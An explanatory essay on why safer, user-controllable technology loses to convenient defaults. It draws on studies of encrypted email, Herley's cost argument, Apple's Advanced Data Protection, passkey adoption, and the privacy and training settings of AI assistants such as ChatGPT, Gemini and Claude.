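# Why Safer, User-Controllable Technology Often Loses to Convenient Defaults

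## What a safety control is and how its adoption is counted

Many digital products have settings and tools that make them safer, but most people who could use them don't. Researchers in computer security and behavioral economics have studied this gap since the 1990s, when most participants in early experiments failed to encrypt their email. Private messaging offers a more recent example. On Instagram, people had to turn on encryption separately for each conversation, and very few did. WhatsApp, which belongs to the same company, encrypts personal chats by default, so nearly everyone who uses it is protected, including people who have never heard of encryption. Both apps offered much the same protection, so its value to users can hardly explain the difference in use. Possible explanations include effort, ignorance, habit, friends' choices and the company's own decisions.

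### The terms

A *safety control* is an optional setting or tool that lets a user lower a risk to themselves or others. Its *default* is its state if the user does nothing. A control is *opt-in* if the user must switch it on, and *opt-out* if it is on until the user switches it off.

The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" get confusing with AI because companies and journalists tend to apply them to what the company does with people's data. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the company trains its models on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". As a safety control this is opt-in, because the protection, keeping one's chats out of training, is off by default, though most people would call the arrangement an opt-out.

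A *locked default* is a default setting that the user cannot change alone. When a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the teenager's account gets extra limits on graphic content, viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* (2025), the parent can switch these limits off, but the teenager cannot.

An *active choice* requires the user to pick an option before continuing, with none selected beforehand. A prompt that requires a response can easily fall short of this. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, began asking users for permission to train on their chats. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users would decide at sign-up and existing users in a pop-up window, and nobody could keep using Claude after October 8 without making a selection. Open Terms Archive's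 *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* classifies the same change as opt-out consent. Both descriptions can be true if the switch in the window is already set to "allow", because users can then agree by pressing the button to continue, without choosing an option themselves.

*Adoption* is the percentage of people able to use a control who have it turned on. *Effective use* means using the control in the way needed to get its protection, which adoption does not guarantee.

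A product can be safer without being under the user's control, and vice versa. In the version of its Copilot assistant released in August 2026, Microsoft does not use people's prompts, files or answers to train foundation models, the large general models on which such products run. The privacy switches that Microsoft lists for the app cover memory, web search, advertising and the sharing of data with its other products, but not training. Users are safer in this respect but have no say in it, and they would have no switch to use if Microsoft changed its policy. Claude has a setting that gives users full control without making them safer. By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics in its memory, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a switch that lets the user include them. Turning it on can only add sensitive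 information to its memory.

### The technologies

*End-to-end encryption* scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's. Only those devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. The company may still see who wrote to whom and when, and anyone holding an unlocked phone can read the messages on it. People can also lose this protection without noticing. For example, Google does not end-to-end encrypt messages that someone creates and sends through its assistant Gemini, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

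A *password manager* is a program that generates a long random password for each account, stores them all in encrypted form and fills them in when needed. The user remembers one master password. The benefit comes from having a different password for each account, because a thief who steals one from an online shop cannot use it at the bank. Someone who installs a manager and saves the same old password in it for forty sites has adopted the control but gets almost none of the benefit.

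An *AI assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, is a program that people instruct in ordinary language. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot's filters check the user's request for harmful content, the system determines whether to search the web, and a model trained on large amounts of text writes an answer using the request, the recent conversation and standing instructions from the company. People tell assistants about their illnesses and their employers' business, so the record of the conversation often needs protecting.

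An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Copilot's agent, Cowork, sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. A user can ignore a bad answer but can't stop a bad email that the agent has already sent. Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and Microsoft warns that hidden malicious instructions can deceive an agent.

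*Training on conversations* means that a company uses people's chats to build its models. Microsoft explains in its guide to the older Copilot app that models learn general relationships in language this way, and that the purpose is not to memorize particular conversations. A cautious user may worry more about who reads the chats. Google has human reviewers read some of them and keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Training is also hard to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a Claude user withdraws permission, the company stops using that person's chats in future training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained.

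### From availability to continued use

A control protects someone only if it is available to them, they know about it, they switch it on, they use it correctly and they keep it on. Some people drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Take 1,000 people who all have a certain control available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of them know about it, half of those switch it on, 60% of those use it correctly and 80% of those keep it on:

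0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12

That leaves 120 people with the protection, even though at least half of those who reached each step got through it. If one account in five also lacks the control, the protected share falls to just under 10% of all accounts. Even if 90% of people got through each of five steps, only 59% would end up with the protection.

If the company switches the control on for everyone, nobody needs to know about it or find it. With the same invented numbers, the share is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Encryption that runs automatically leaves users little to get wrong and little reason to turn it off, so its share can come close to 100%.

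Surveys, company figures and laboratory studies measure different parts of this chain. Survey researchers ask people what they have heard of and what they remember doing. A company can count the accounts that have a control switched on, but it often cannot tell whether their owners understand it. Laboratory researchers give people a control and watch whether they can work it. Suppose that, in the example, people who misuse the control keep it on as often as everyone else. A survey of people who know about the control would find that 50% had switched it on. The company would later count it on in 200 of 1,000 accounts, or 20%. A laboratory study might find that 60% of people can work it. All of these figures would be correct, but none would measure the share of people who have the protection, which is 12%.

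Multiplying figures from separate studies does not solve the problem either. Each fraction has to be measured among people who completed the previous step, and laboratory volunteers did not necessarily go looking for the setting on their own.

At each step, ChatGPT's setting for opting out of training reaches fewer people or protects less of their data. Some users may not have the setting because a parent or employer has restricted it. Others must open the account menu, then Settings, then Data controls to find it. Turning it off doesn't cover voice mode or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which have their own training controls. If the user later presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only in that browser.

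### The controls in today's AI assistants

What users give up by refusing to let a company train on their chats depends on the company. ChatGPT users who turn training off keep their chat history. Google ties training to a broader setting called Keep Activity, which also saves the user's chats. According to Google, turning it off disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube, among other services, so a person who objects only to training loses a good part of the assistant. Google does not train on voice recordings or live video unless the user agrees. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. OpenAI does not train on content from business customers' workspaces by default.

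**Temporary chats.** A temporary chat is a single conversation that is not saved to the user's history, added to memory or used for training. Claude's version is the incognito chat. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* confirms that incognito chats are not used for training even when the user has otherwise given permission. The user has to start one each time. OpenAI may still keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 72 hours. On Claude's workplace plans, the organization's owners can export them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

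Memory lets an assistant carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers, while Claude does not store such information by default. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the same is true of Claude. *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to turn memory off but does not give the default. Popular Science reports that it is on, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* gives the same default for Gemini.

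**Protections for teenagers.** In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August it has had a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. Adults whom the software misjudges can leave it by verifying their age (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Parents can set quiet hours or turn off memory and model training only if their account is linked to the teenager's. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified. A teenager whose parents do nothing gets only the automatic protections. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the parental controls are optional and that OpenAI admits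 its automated systems make mistakes.

**Approval of actions.** Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before most file edits and commands. In current versions, a second AI model reviews actions instead, and users who want to approve them personally must switch to manual mode. Gemini users can choose among four permission levels, from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". Cowork leaves sensitive actions for the user to approve.

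The table classifies the main controls on personal accounts by their defaults as of early December 2026.

| Protection | Product | If the user does nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats stay out of training | ChatGPT | OpenAI trains on them | Opt-in |
| Chats stay out of training | Gemini, age 18 and over | Google trains on them | Opt-in |
| Chats stay out of training | Claude | Anthropic requires a decision | Active choice, or opt-in if "allow" is preselected |
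| Chats stay out of training | Copilot, updated app | Microsoft does not train on them | No user control |
| Temporary chat | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | The chat is an ordinary one | Opt-in |
| No memory across chats | ChatGPT | Memory is on, as Popular Science reports | Opt-in |
| No memory across chats | Gemini | Google has memory on | Opt-in |
| No memory across chats | Claude | Anthropic has memory on | Opt-in |
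| Sensitive topics stay out of memory | Claude | Anthropic leaves them out | Opt-out |
| Teen protections | ChatGPT | OpenAI applies them automatically | Locked default |
| Personal approval of actions | Claude Code | Anthropic has a second model review them | Opt-in |

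## Friction: what a safety control costs its user

*Friction* is the time, effort and attention a control takes to use, and the risk of error it adds. *Setup friction* is the one-time work of finding the control, installing it and learning what it does, all before it does anything for the user. *Per-use friction* comes back every time. Turning off training in ChatGPT takes a few taps, but someone who relies on temporary chats has to remember to start one for each sensitive question. *Failure risk* is what the user could lose if something goes wrong. A forgotten master password can lock someone out of every account in their password manager. Most people never suffer such a loss, but the thought of it can put them off using the control.

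Turning a safety control on for everyone removes most of the effort of setting it up, but not any daily effort it requires. It can also make failures worse, because people who never chose the control have not prepared for it to lock them out.

### Encrypted email in the laboratory

The first formal test of encrypted email with ordinary users involved PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program in which each person has a public key to share and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key, but only her private key can decrypt it. Someone who wants to send Alice an encrypted message therefore needs her public key, not their own. Alice can also *sign* a message with her private key, so that anyone with her public key can check that it came from her.

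In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, which they chose because its interface was good by the standards of the time. They recruited 12 experienced email users, none of whom could describe the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. They had to generate a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the colleagues' public keys, sign the message with their own private key and encrypt it with the five public keys. Participants had the manuals, and an experimenter who played the colleagues by email answered questions and complained when a message was unreadable.

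Four of the 12 participants sent the team a correctly encrypted message. Three emailed the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two of them noticed their mistake immediately, but the third, who never worked out how to encrypt anything, seemed to believe that the program had done it for him.

Most of the others could find the right button but didn't understand the keys. Seven people encrypted the message using only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Two of the seven got it right before time ran out, after fairly explicit hints. Another participant generated a new key pair for each colleague himself. These mistakes are reasonable for anyone who thinks of keys as locking and unlocking a door. Whitten and Tygar had warned that PGP's pictures of keys and padlocks would encourage that idea.

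A sample of 12 is too small to estimate what share of the public would fail. But the participants had advantages over people at home. They had been told to use encryption, had an hour and a half for one email, and were told when they got it wrong. Whitten and Tygar point out that people normally sit down to send email, not to manage their security, and doubt that many of their frustrated participants would have kept using PGP in real life.

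People were still making the same mistake sixteen years later. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail services such as Gmail. Ten pairs of friends, all students, took part, with the members of each pair in separate rooms. One had to send the other sensitive tax information, and the friend had to send back an encrypted confirmation code. Each pair had 30 to 45 minutes.

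One pair out of ten succeeded. It took them the full 45 minutes, and they were the only pair in which anyone had previously learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. In two pairs, the recipient saw scrambled text and didn't realize they needed to install Mailvelope to read it. One participant emailed his friend his private key and its password, which made the message readable but defeated the purpose of encrypting it.

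Participants rated Mailvelope 34.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. That puts it in the bottom 15% of systems. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Encrypted email competes with phone calls, which need no setup, as well as with ordinary email.

The same research group also tested Private WebMail, a much easier system. It too runs inside Gmail, but it manages the keys for the user. For *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) built two versions. In the automatic version, one click on "Send encrypted" encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the user clicked "Encrypt", saw the scrambled text and then clicked "Send". An earlier study had suggested that the manual method helped people understand what was happening and make fewer mistakes, but it had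 compared two very different programs.

The 51 participants gave the automatic version an average of 79.1 and the manual version 81.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). They sent sensitive information unprotected in only 6 of 306 tasks. The researchers also found no clear difference in understanding or mistakes, but they estimated they would have needed 774 participants to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

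So an extra click took people almost no effort, while nearly everyone who tried Mailvelope had failed at managing keys. The number of steps is a poor measure of friction, because a step that people understand takes little effort. Ruoti and colleagues even slowed Private WebMail down on purpose. An earlier version had worked so fast that users doubted it had really encrypted their email, so for 1.5 seconds per recipient, the new one displayed a message that encryption was under way.

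The comparison between Mailvelope and Private WebMail is rougher than the one between the two versions, since the tasks differed and Private WebMail came with tutorials. In their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues class the original Private WebMail, the easier system, with those that use key escrow, in which a third party has access to users' keys. They consider such systems less secure than traditional PGP. PGP is harder to use partly because it doesn't require users to trust anyone else with their keys.

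### The case for ignoring security advice

All these researchers treated failure to use encryption as a problem of design. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research went further and argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. The argument in Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, has three premises:

1. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, often daily, whether or not anyone ever attacks them.
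2. The advice benefits only the people who would otherwise have become victims, so its total benefit cannot exceed the total harm that the attack does.
3. Most attacks succeed against few people in a given year, and those people mainly lose time, because banks usually refund the money.

Suppose a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack each year, each victim suffers harm *H*, and following the advice costs each user *c* a year. If the advice lowers the risk by Δ*p*, it is worth following only when *c* < Δ*p* × *H*. Since the risk cannot fall by more than *p*, advice that costs more than *p* × *H* does more harm than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

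Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals steal passwords with fake websites. The usual advice was to read a site's address carefully before logging in. Herley took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. The expected loss per user was then:

0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

If checking addresses takes one minute a day, following the advice takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much time as the attack does. Even advice that eliminated phishing would have to take less than about 0.36 seconds a day to be worthwhile. Herley also valued the time of 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage. By that measure, phishing cost its victims $96 million a year in time, and the advice would cost $15.9 billion.

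The estimates are old and the minute a day is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on either. At a minute a day, the advice would break even only if phishing caught 61% of users every year. Even at one second a day, checking would take about six minutes a year, nearly three times the expected loss.

It is less clear that this is why people ignore the advice, since hardly anyone knows the 0.37% figure. Herley argues that people learn from experience that nothing much happens when they ignore warnings. That is plausible, but somebody who never thought about the matter would behave the same way. The averages also don't apply to everyone. A journalist with confidential sources or someone with an abusive former partner faces a higher risk and a much larger loss than the typical user, so the same advice could be well worth their time. Herley himself recommended aiming advice at the people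 most at risk.

A more basic objection is that one user's lapse can harm other people. A criminal who takes over an email account can use it to defraud the owner's friends, and attackers use infected computers to attack strangers. The calculation above includes only the victim's own time. Herley also considers the money that banks lose, but US phishing losses of $60 million a year come to just 33 cents per online adult. Neither figure includes harm that spreads from one user to another.

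If each successful attack also does harm *E* to other people, the advice is worthwhile for society when *c* < Δ*p* × (*H* + *E*), but a self-interested user still compares *c* only with Δ*p* × *H*. Suppose a control takes ten minutes to set up and lasts five years, which works out to two minutes a year. If it halves the risk of phishing, it saves its owner 1.11 minutes a year, so the owner is better off skipping it. If other people also lose ten hours for each hijacked account, the total saving doubles to 2.22 minutes a year, and everyone would be better off if everyone set up the control.

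This objection doesn't justify the advice to read web addresses. If following it takes a minute a day, each victim would have to take up more than 1,600 hours of other people's time before the advice saved more time than it used. The objection is much stronger for controls that take a few minutes once, which are also the ones a company can most easily set up for its users.

### When Apple cannot reset the account

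Some controls create a new risk for the user. Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people keep in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, including their photos, notes and device backups. With the setting on, the data stays secure even if someone breaks into Apple's servers, according to Apple's *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*. But Apple then no longer holds the keys it would otherwise use to help customers who lose access to their accounts, so they could lose their data.

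The drawback is that Apple can no longer recover the data. A customer who loses access has to use the passcode of one of their devices, a *recovery contact* (a friend or relative whose own Apple device can supply a code) or a *recovery key* (a secret 28-character code). Apple requires customers to set up at least one recovery contact or recovery key before they can turn the setting on.

Advanced Data Protection also requires fairly recent software on every device on the account, so one old tablet can keep a user from turning it on until they update the tablet or remove it from the account. Apple then turns off access to iCloud through a web browser. Users can turn web access back on, but they have to approve each temporary session from a trusted device. Shared folders are end-to-end encrypted only if everyone sharing them has turned on Advanced Data Protection.

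These are nuisances, but someone who loses every means of recovery could lose years of photographs. PGP had the same weakness. Whitten and Tygar warned that a user who deleted a private key without a backup could never decrypt messages encrypted for that key, and they noted that PGP's suggested location for the backup was PGP's own folder on the same computer. One of their participants forgot her pass phrase during the 90-minute test.

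The risk that users will permanently lose their data is a serious obstacle to making Advanced Data Protection the default. Apple could switch on the encryption for everyone, but it can't choose a trusted friend for each customer or make sure that they keep a 28-character code somewhere safe. If Apple kept a copy of the code, it could again unlock their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 lost every means of recovery each year. With a default covering 100 million accounts, 100,000 people a year would lose their photos and backups, and most of them would never have asked for the protection. People who opt in today have at least been warned and made some preparations.

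End-to-end encryption can still be a default, though. Apple's *Advanced Data Protection Analytics & Privacy* confirms that Apple already uses it for passwords and health data under its standard settings. People can usually reset a lost password, but they can't retake the photos of a child's first birthday. Encrypting messages by default is easier still, because someone who loses their phone can get new keys on the next one and keep chatting, while an encrypted archive is useless without the old keys.

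Apple could also make every new customer choose a recovery method during phone setup. More people would then have the protection, but everyone would have to do the extra setup, including those who don't care about the protection. Apple collects data on how often people who use the setting fail to recover their accounts, and anyone deciding whether to make it the default would need that figure.

### Controls that save effort

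Some safety controls make technology easier to use, so people can want them without caring about security or privacy at all. Touching a fingerprint sensor is quicker than typing a passcode, which gives people who find passcodes tedious a reason to lock their phones. An ad blocker, a browser add-on that stops pages from loading advertisements, makes pages cleaner and often faster, and can also block tracking. It has a small drawback, because it sometimes breaks a page and the user has to switch it off for that site.

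A *passkey*, which replaces a password, is a more ambitious example. It uses a pair of keys, like PGP, but the user never has to understand them. The user's device or password manager creates a new pair for each website, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key. There is no password to remember or steal. A passkey made for a bank's website also won't work on a fake copy of it, so the user no longer needs to study web addresses for a minute a day.

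The *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) uses figures from nine member companies of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. According to the index, 93% of sign-ins with passkeys succeeded, against 63% with other methods, and they took 8.5 seconds on average instead of 31.2. The comparison is with traditional multi-factor methods, such as a password followed by a code sent to a phone, so the advantage over a password alone is probably smaller. Still, if a passkey takes a minute to set up and saves 22.7 seconds each time, the user has saved more time than the setup took by the third sign-in.

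For *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), the FIDO Alliance also commissioned a survey in April 2026 of 11,000 adults in ten countries, all of whom regularly log in to online services. The table shows its results beside those from the nine companies.

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who know about passkeys | 90% | Survey, 2026 |
| People with a passkey on at least one account | 75% | Survey, 2026 |
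| People who regularly use passkeys when available | 49% | Survey, 2026 |
| Accounts that could have a passkey | 93% | Nine companies, 2025 |
| Accounts that have one | 36% | Nine companies, 2025 |
| Sign-ins that use one | 26% | Nine companies, 2025 |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone with 25 accounts and a single passkey counts toward the 75%, yet may still type passwords almost everywhere. In more recent data on actual sign-ins, Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager, found that passkeys account for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that passkey use in Dashlane's data has doubled but remains fairly low. Dashlane and the FIDO Alliance both want passkeys to succeed, so their disappointing numbers are easier to believe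 than their flattering ones.

Passkeys are still an enormous success compared with encrypted email. FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion are in use. But they should be further ahead by now if people simply chose whatever took the least effort. Part of the reason they aren't is that users have to set one up for each site, while the old password usually still works. Passkeys also save little time on a site that keeps people signed in for months. And some people may worry about what happens if they lose their phone, which is the same risk that Apple's customers face.

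Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why people still use passwords. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Yubico and Okta, two companies that sell sign-in technology, in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with passwords. Some may have had no choice, since employers decide which sign-in methods their systems accept. In a separate FIDO Alliance survey of organizations with at least 500 employees, 68% were using, introducing or testing passkeys for staff, so almost a third were not.

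### Easy encrypted email that few people use

Encrypted email has become easy to use but has not taken off, so friction can't be the whole explanation. Proton Mail, a Swiss service, handles the keys automatically and looks much like Gmail. Usman, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Distrust of big tech and a desire for privacy*, consider usability "unlikely to remain a significant obstacle" to such services. Yet Proton Mail claimed 70 million users at the time and its German competitor Tutanota several million, while billions of people used ordinary email.

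Usman and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 12 countries who had chosen Proton Mail. Many wanted to get away from Google and other large technology companies, and some disliked targeted advertising or wanted an account that nobody could connect to their real name. About half didn't know how the service protected their data, and some wrongly thought that Proton could read all their messages. They had all made the effort to set up the service, and using it took almost no extra effort. Yet they rarely sent or received encrypted email, because most of the people they wrote to used other services.

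The effort has only moved to other tasks. The recipient also has to do something to get the full protection, and anyone who changes email provider has to tell all their contacts. A defender of the friction theory could count these tasks as friction, but they depend on how many other people have already joined, and Proton cannot remove them by improving its own screens. If friction includes every reason why a product is less attractive than its rival, no evidence could disprove the theory, and designers couldn't use it to decide what to fix.

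The Private WebMail study points to another limit. The tool's overall score of 80 was the highest anyone had reported for a secure email tool, and 42 of the 51 participants wanted to start using it. All of them wanted to encrypt their sensitive email, but more than half rejected the idea of encrypting everything. The study did not track whether they used encryption afterward. Even a simple tool is easy to forget when someone wants it only occasionally, such as for sending a tax form.

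The Proton Mail interviews don't show why billions of other people never signed up. The participants were an unusual group, since 20 of the 25 had a university degree and 12 had a technical background. Usman and colleagues also did not run a usability test, so the judgment about usability rests on earlier research and on how the services look and work. But the participants cared enough about privacy to change their email provider, and they already had a working encryption tool. When the interviewers asked how they would send something sensitive, none mentioned end-to-end encryption. They suggested sending it by post or meeting in person, and one preferred a text message, while admitting that the phone company could read it.

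## Why concern about privacy so rarely leads to action

Most people who say they are concerned about privacy do very little about it, a gap researchers call the *privacy paradox*. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes some of the early evidence. In one experiment, nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, so most did both. In another, shoppers chose between two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper store even if it asked for more, and they showed no preference when the prices were the same.

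The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that researchers have confused general attitudes about privacy with decisions about particular pieces of data, and this confusion accounts for some of the apparent gap between concern and action. Someone can worry a great deal about their medical records and still happily give a shop their address. The gap is harder to explain when the worry and the behavior concern the same data, as when people dislike a company using their chats but leave on the setting that allows it.

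### Four explanations

1. *Indifference.* People don't care much about privacy, whatever they tell a survey. If so, they will sell their data cheaply even when the terms are plain, and neither more information nor an easier switch will change much.
2. *Ignorance.* People care, but they don't know what happens to their data or that they can stop it. Telling them should lead many of them to act.
3. *Resignation.* People care and know about the control but doubt that it will help, perhaps because they don't trust the company to honor it. Proof that the control works should then do more than another warning about the risk.
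4. *Convenience.* People care, but the effort comes now and the benefit comes later, if at all. A small reward or one extra click should then change what they do, even if they know the facts.

People can have different reasons for not acting on their privacy concerns, and one person can have several. According to the convenience explanation, people skip precautions that are worth the effort by their own standards, whereas Herley argues that users skip security precautions because they aren't worth the effort.

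### What users of AI assistants know

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of AI users nationally. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

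The 18% figure makes people look more passive than they are, because it uses payment as the test of concern when many of the controls are free. The 60% figure is more informative, because people who don't know that a company trains on their chats have no reason to look for a way to stop it.

Awareness was also low in the UK two years earlier. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked them whether the chatbot's company used people's inputs to improve it, and whether users could opt out.

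| Answer | Does the company use your inputs? | Can you opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35.8% | 14.1% |
| No | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Don't know | 53.8% | 76.5% |

The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they can't show whether awareness has risen or fallen. But more than twice as many people knew that their chats might be used for training as knew that they could prevent it, and a user needs to know both to opt out.

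Many of the British users protected their privacy without using settings. Of those who used chatbots in their free time, 36.7% said they didn't enter sensitive information, and another 13% said they always edited it first, such as by changing names. About a quarter never edited anything. These figures are self-reported, and Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks for help with depression may not think of that as sharing sensitive data. Still, a researcher who counts only settings will miss people who withhold sensitive information. Concern was a poor predictor of who took care. Unease about the chatbot helped predict editing at work but not at home, and the statistical models explained very little of the variation between people.

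### Does knowledge lead to action?

Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting their history, using memory controls, using an assistant while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. The list does not include the training switch.

Zou then ran a regression, which estimates how the number of steps taken varies with one factor when the other measured factors are held equal. People who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations had taken 0.34 more steps than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that action is "gated by knowledge, not concern".

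The estimates for knowledge and concern are on different scales, because knowledge is recorded as yes or no while concern spans four points. The estimated difference between the least and most concerned people is therefore 4 × 0.167 = 0.67 steps, about twice the difference between people with and without the knowledge. Both estimates are about six times their standard errors (6.1 for knowledge, 5.8 for concern), so neither is likely to be due to chance. Concern does little to explain who acts partly because it varies so little, with four in five people rating theirs a 4 or a 5.

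The regression also can't show that informing people would make them act. Acting might instead lead to knowledge, since someone who opens the settings to turn off memory can come across the training switch. A third factor, such as curiosity about software, could also lead people both to know more about its policies and to use more of its features. Zou adjusted for education, income, age and the number of assistants people used, among other things, but nobody can adjust for every such trait.

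Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, informing the 60% who don't know would raise the average by only about 0.2 steps per user (0.6 × 0.34). Among people with equal knowledge and concern, someone 40 years older had taken about 0.32 fewer steps, which is similar to the 0.34-step gap between those who know and those who don't.

The regression's variables together account for 18% of the variation in how many steps people take to protect their privacy (R² = 0.18). Knowledge may still have a real effect, but the model is missing most of what separates people who act from people who don't.

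### What people say they would pay

Zou also tried to put a price on privacy. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of refusing both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because these varied independently, Zou could estimate how much each one affected participants' choices.

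The method, called a conditional logit, gives each plan a score *V* that adds up the effects of its features and its price. The probability of choosing plan A over plan B is then:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

A feature's dollar value is its effect on the score divided by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. If human review lowers a plan's score as much as an $11.20 increase in the monthly price would, then avoiding human review is worth $11.20 a month.

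| What the user avoids | Average value per month | For the least sensitive tasks | For the most sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

A typical user would pay $2 a month more for a plan that didn't train on their chats, but not $4 more. The amount users would pay rises with the sensitivity of the task, which suggests that they were thinking about what they had to lose. It also rises with concern about privacy, to almost $7 a month among the most concerned users, so people's stated concern does at least match what they say they would pay.

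But nobody in the experiment paid anything, and people spend imaginary money more easily than their own. The experiment also drew their attention to privacy in a way that a real sign-up page rarely does. Zou left out the choices in which people refused both plans, so the values apply only to people willing to take one of them. The order of the three values is probably more reliable than the amounts. Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in how people use AI assistants, though the hypothetical money is the most obvious problem.

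If people really value the protection at $2.97 a month, it is worth about $36 a year to them, and a ChatGPT user can get it free by turning off training with a few taps. Even if people overstated its value tenfold, $3.60 a year would still be worth a minute's effort. People who leave training on must therefore either care much less than they say or be stopped by something other than the effort.

The gap between $11.20 and $2.97 suggests that some people may leave the switch that stops training alone because it doesn't solve their problem, not because they are ignorant or lazy. Stopping training doesn't necessarily stop employees or contractors from reading a chat, which is what bothers people most.

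### Experiments with small costs and rewards

In the best-known field experiment on the subject, MIT gave students some Bitcoin and invited them to choose a digital wallet to keep it in. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) report the results from thousands of students in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order alone affected which wallet students chose, often in sharp contrast with their stated privacy preferences. Svirsky (2018) notes in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* that there were only four wallets and that students' stated preferences didn't predict their choices at all.

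Athey and colleagues found that far fewer students protected their friends' privacy when they were offered a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. They also found that reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, and that more information about the trade-offs did not bring students' choices closer to their stated preferences.

MIT students are better equipped than most people to compare four digital wallets, yet they still followed the order in which the wallets were listed. This counts against ignorance as the explanation. But students trying out free Bitcoin may not have thought the choice mattered much, and might take more care over a bank account.

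Small inconveniences also affect how people respond to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners that ask people to accept cookies. When the design was not manipulative, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many people to choose one that was easier to reach.

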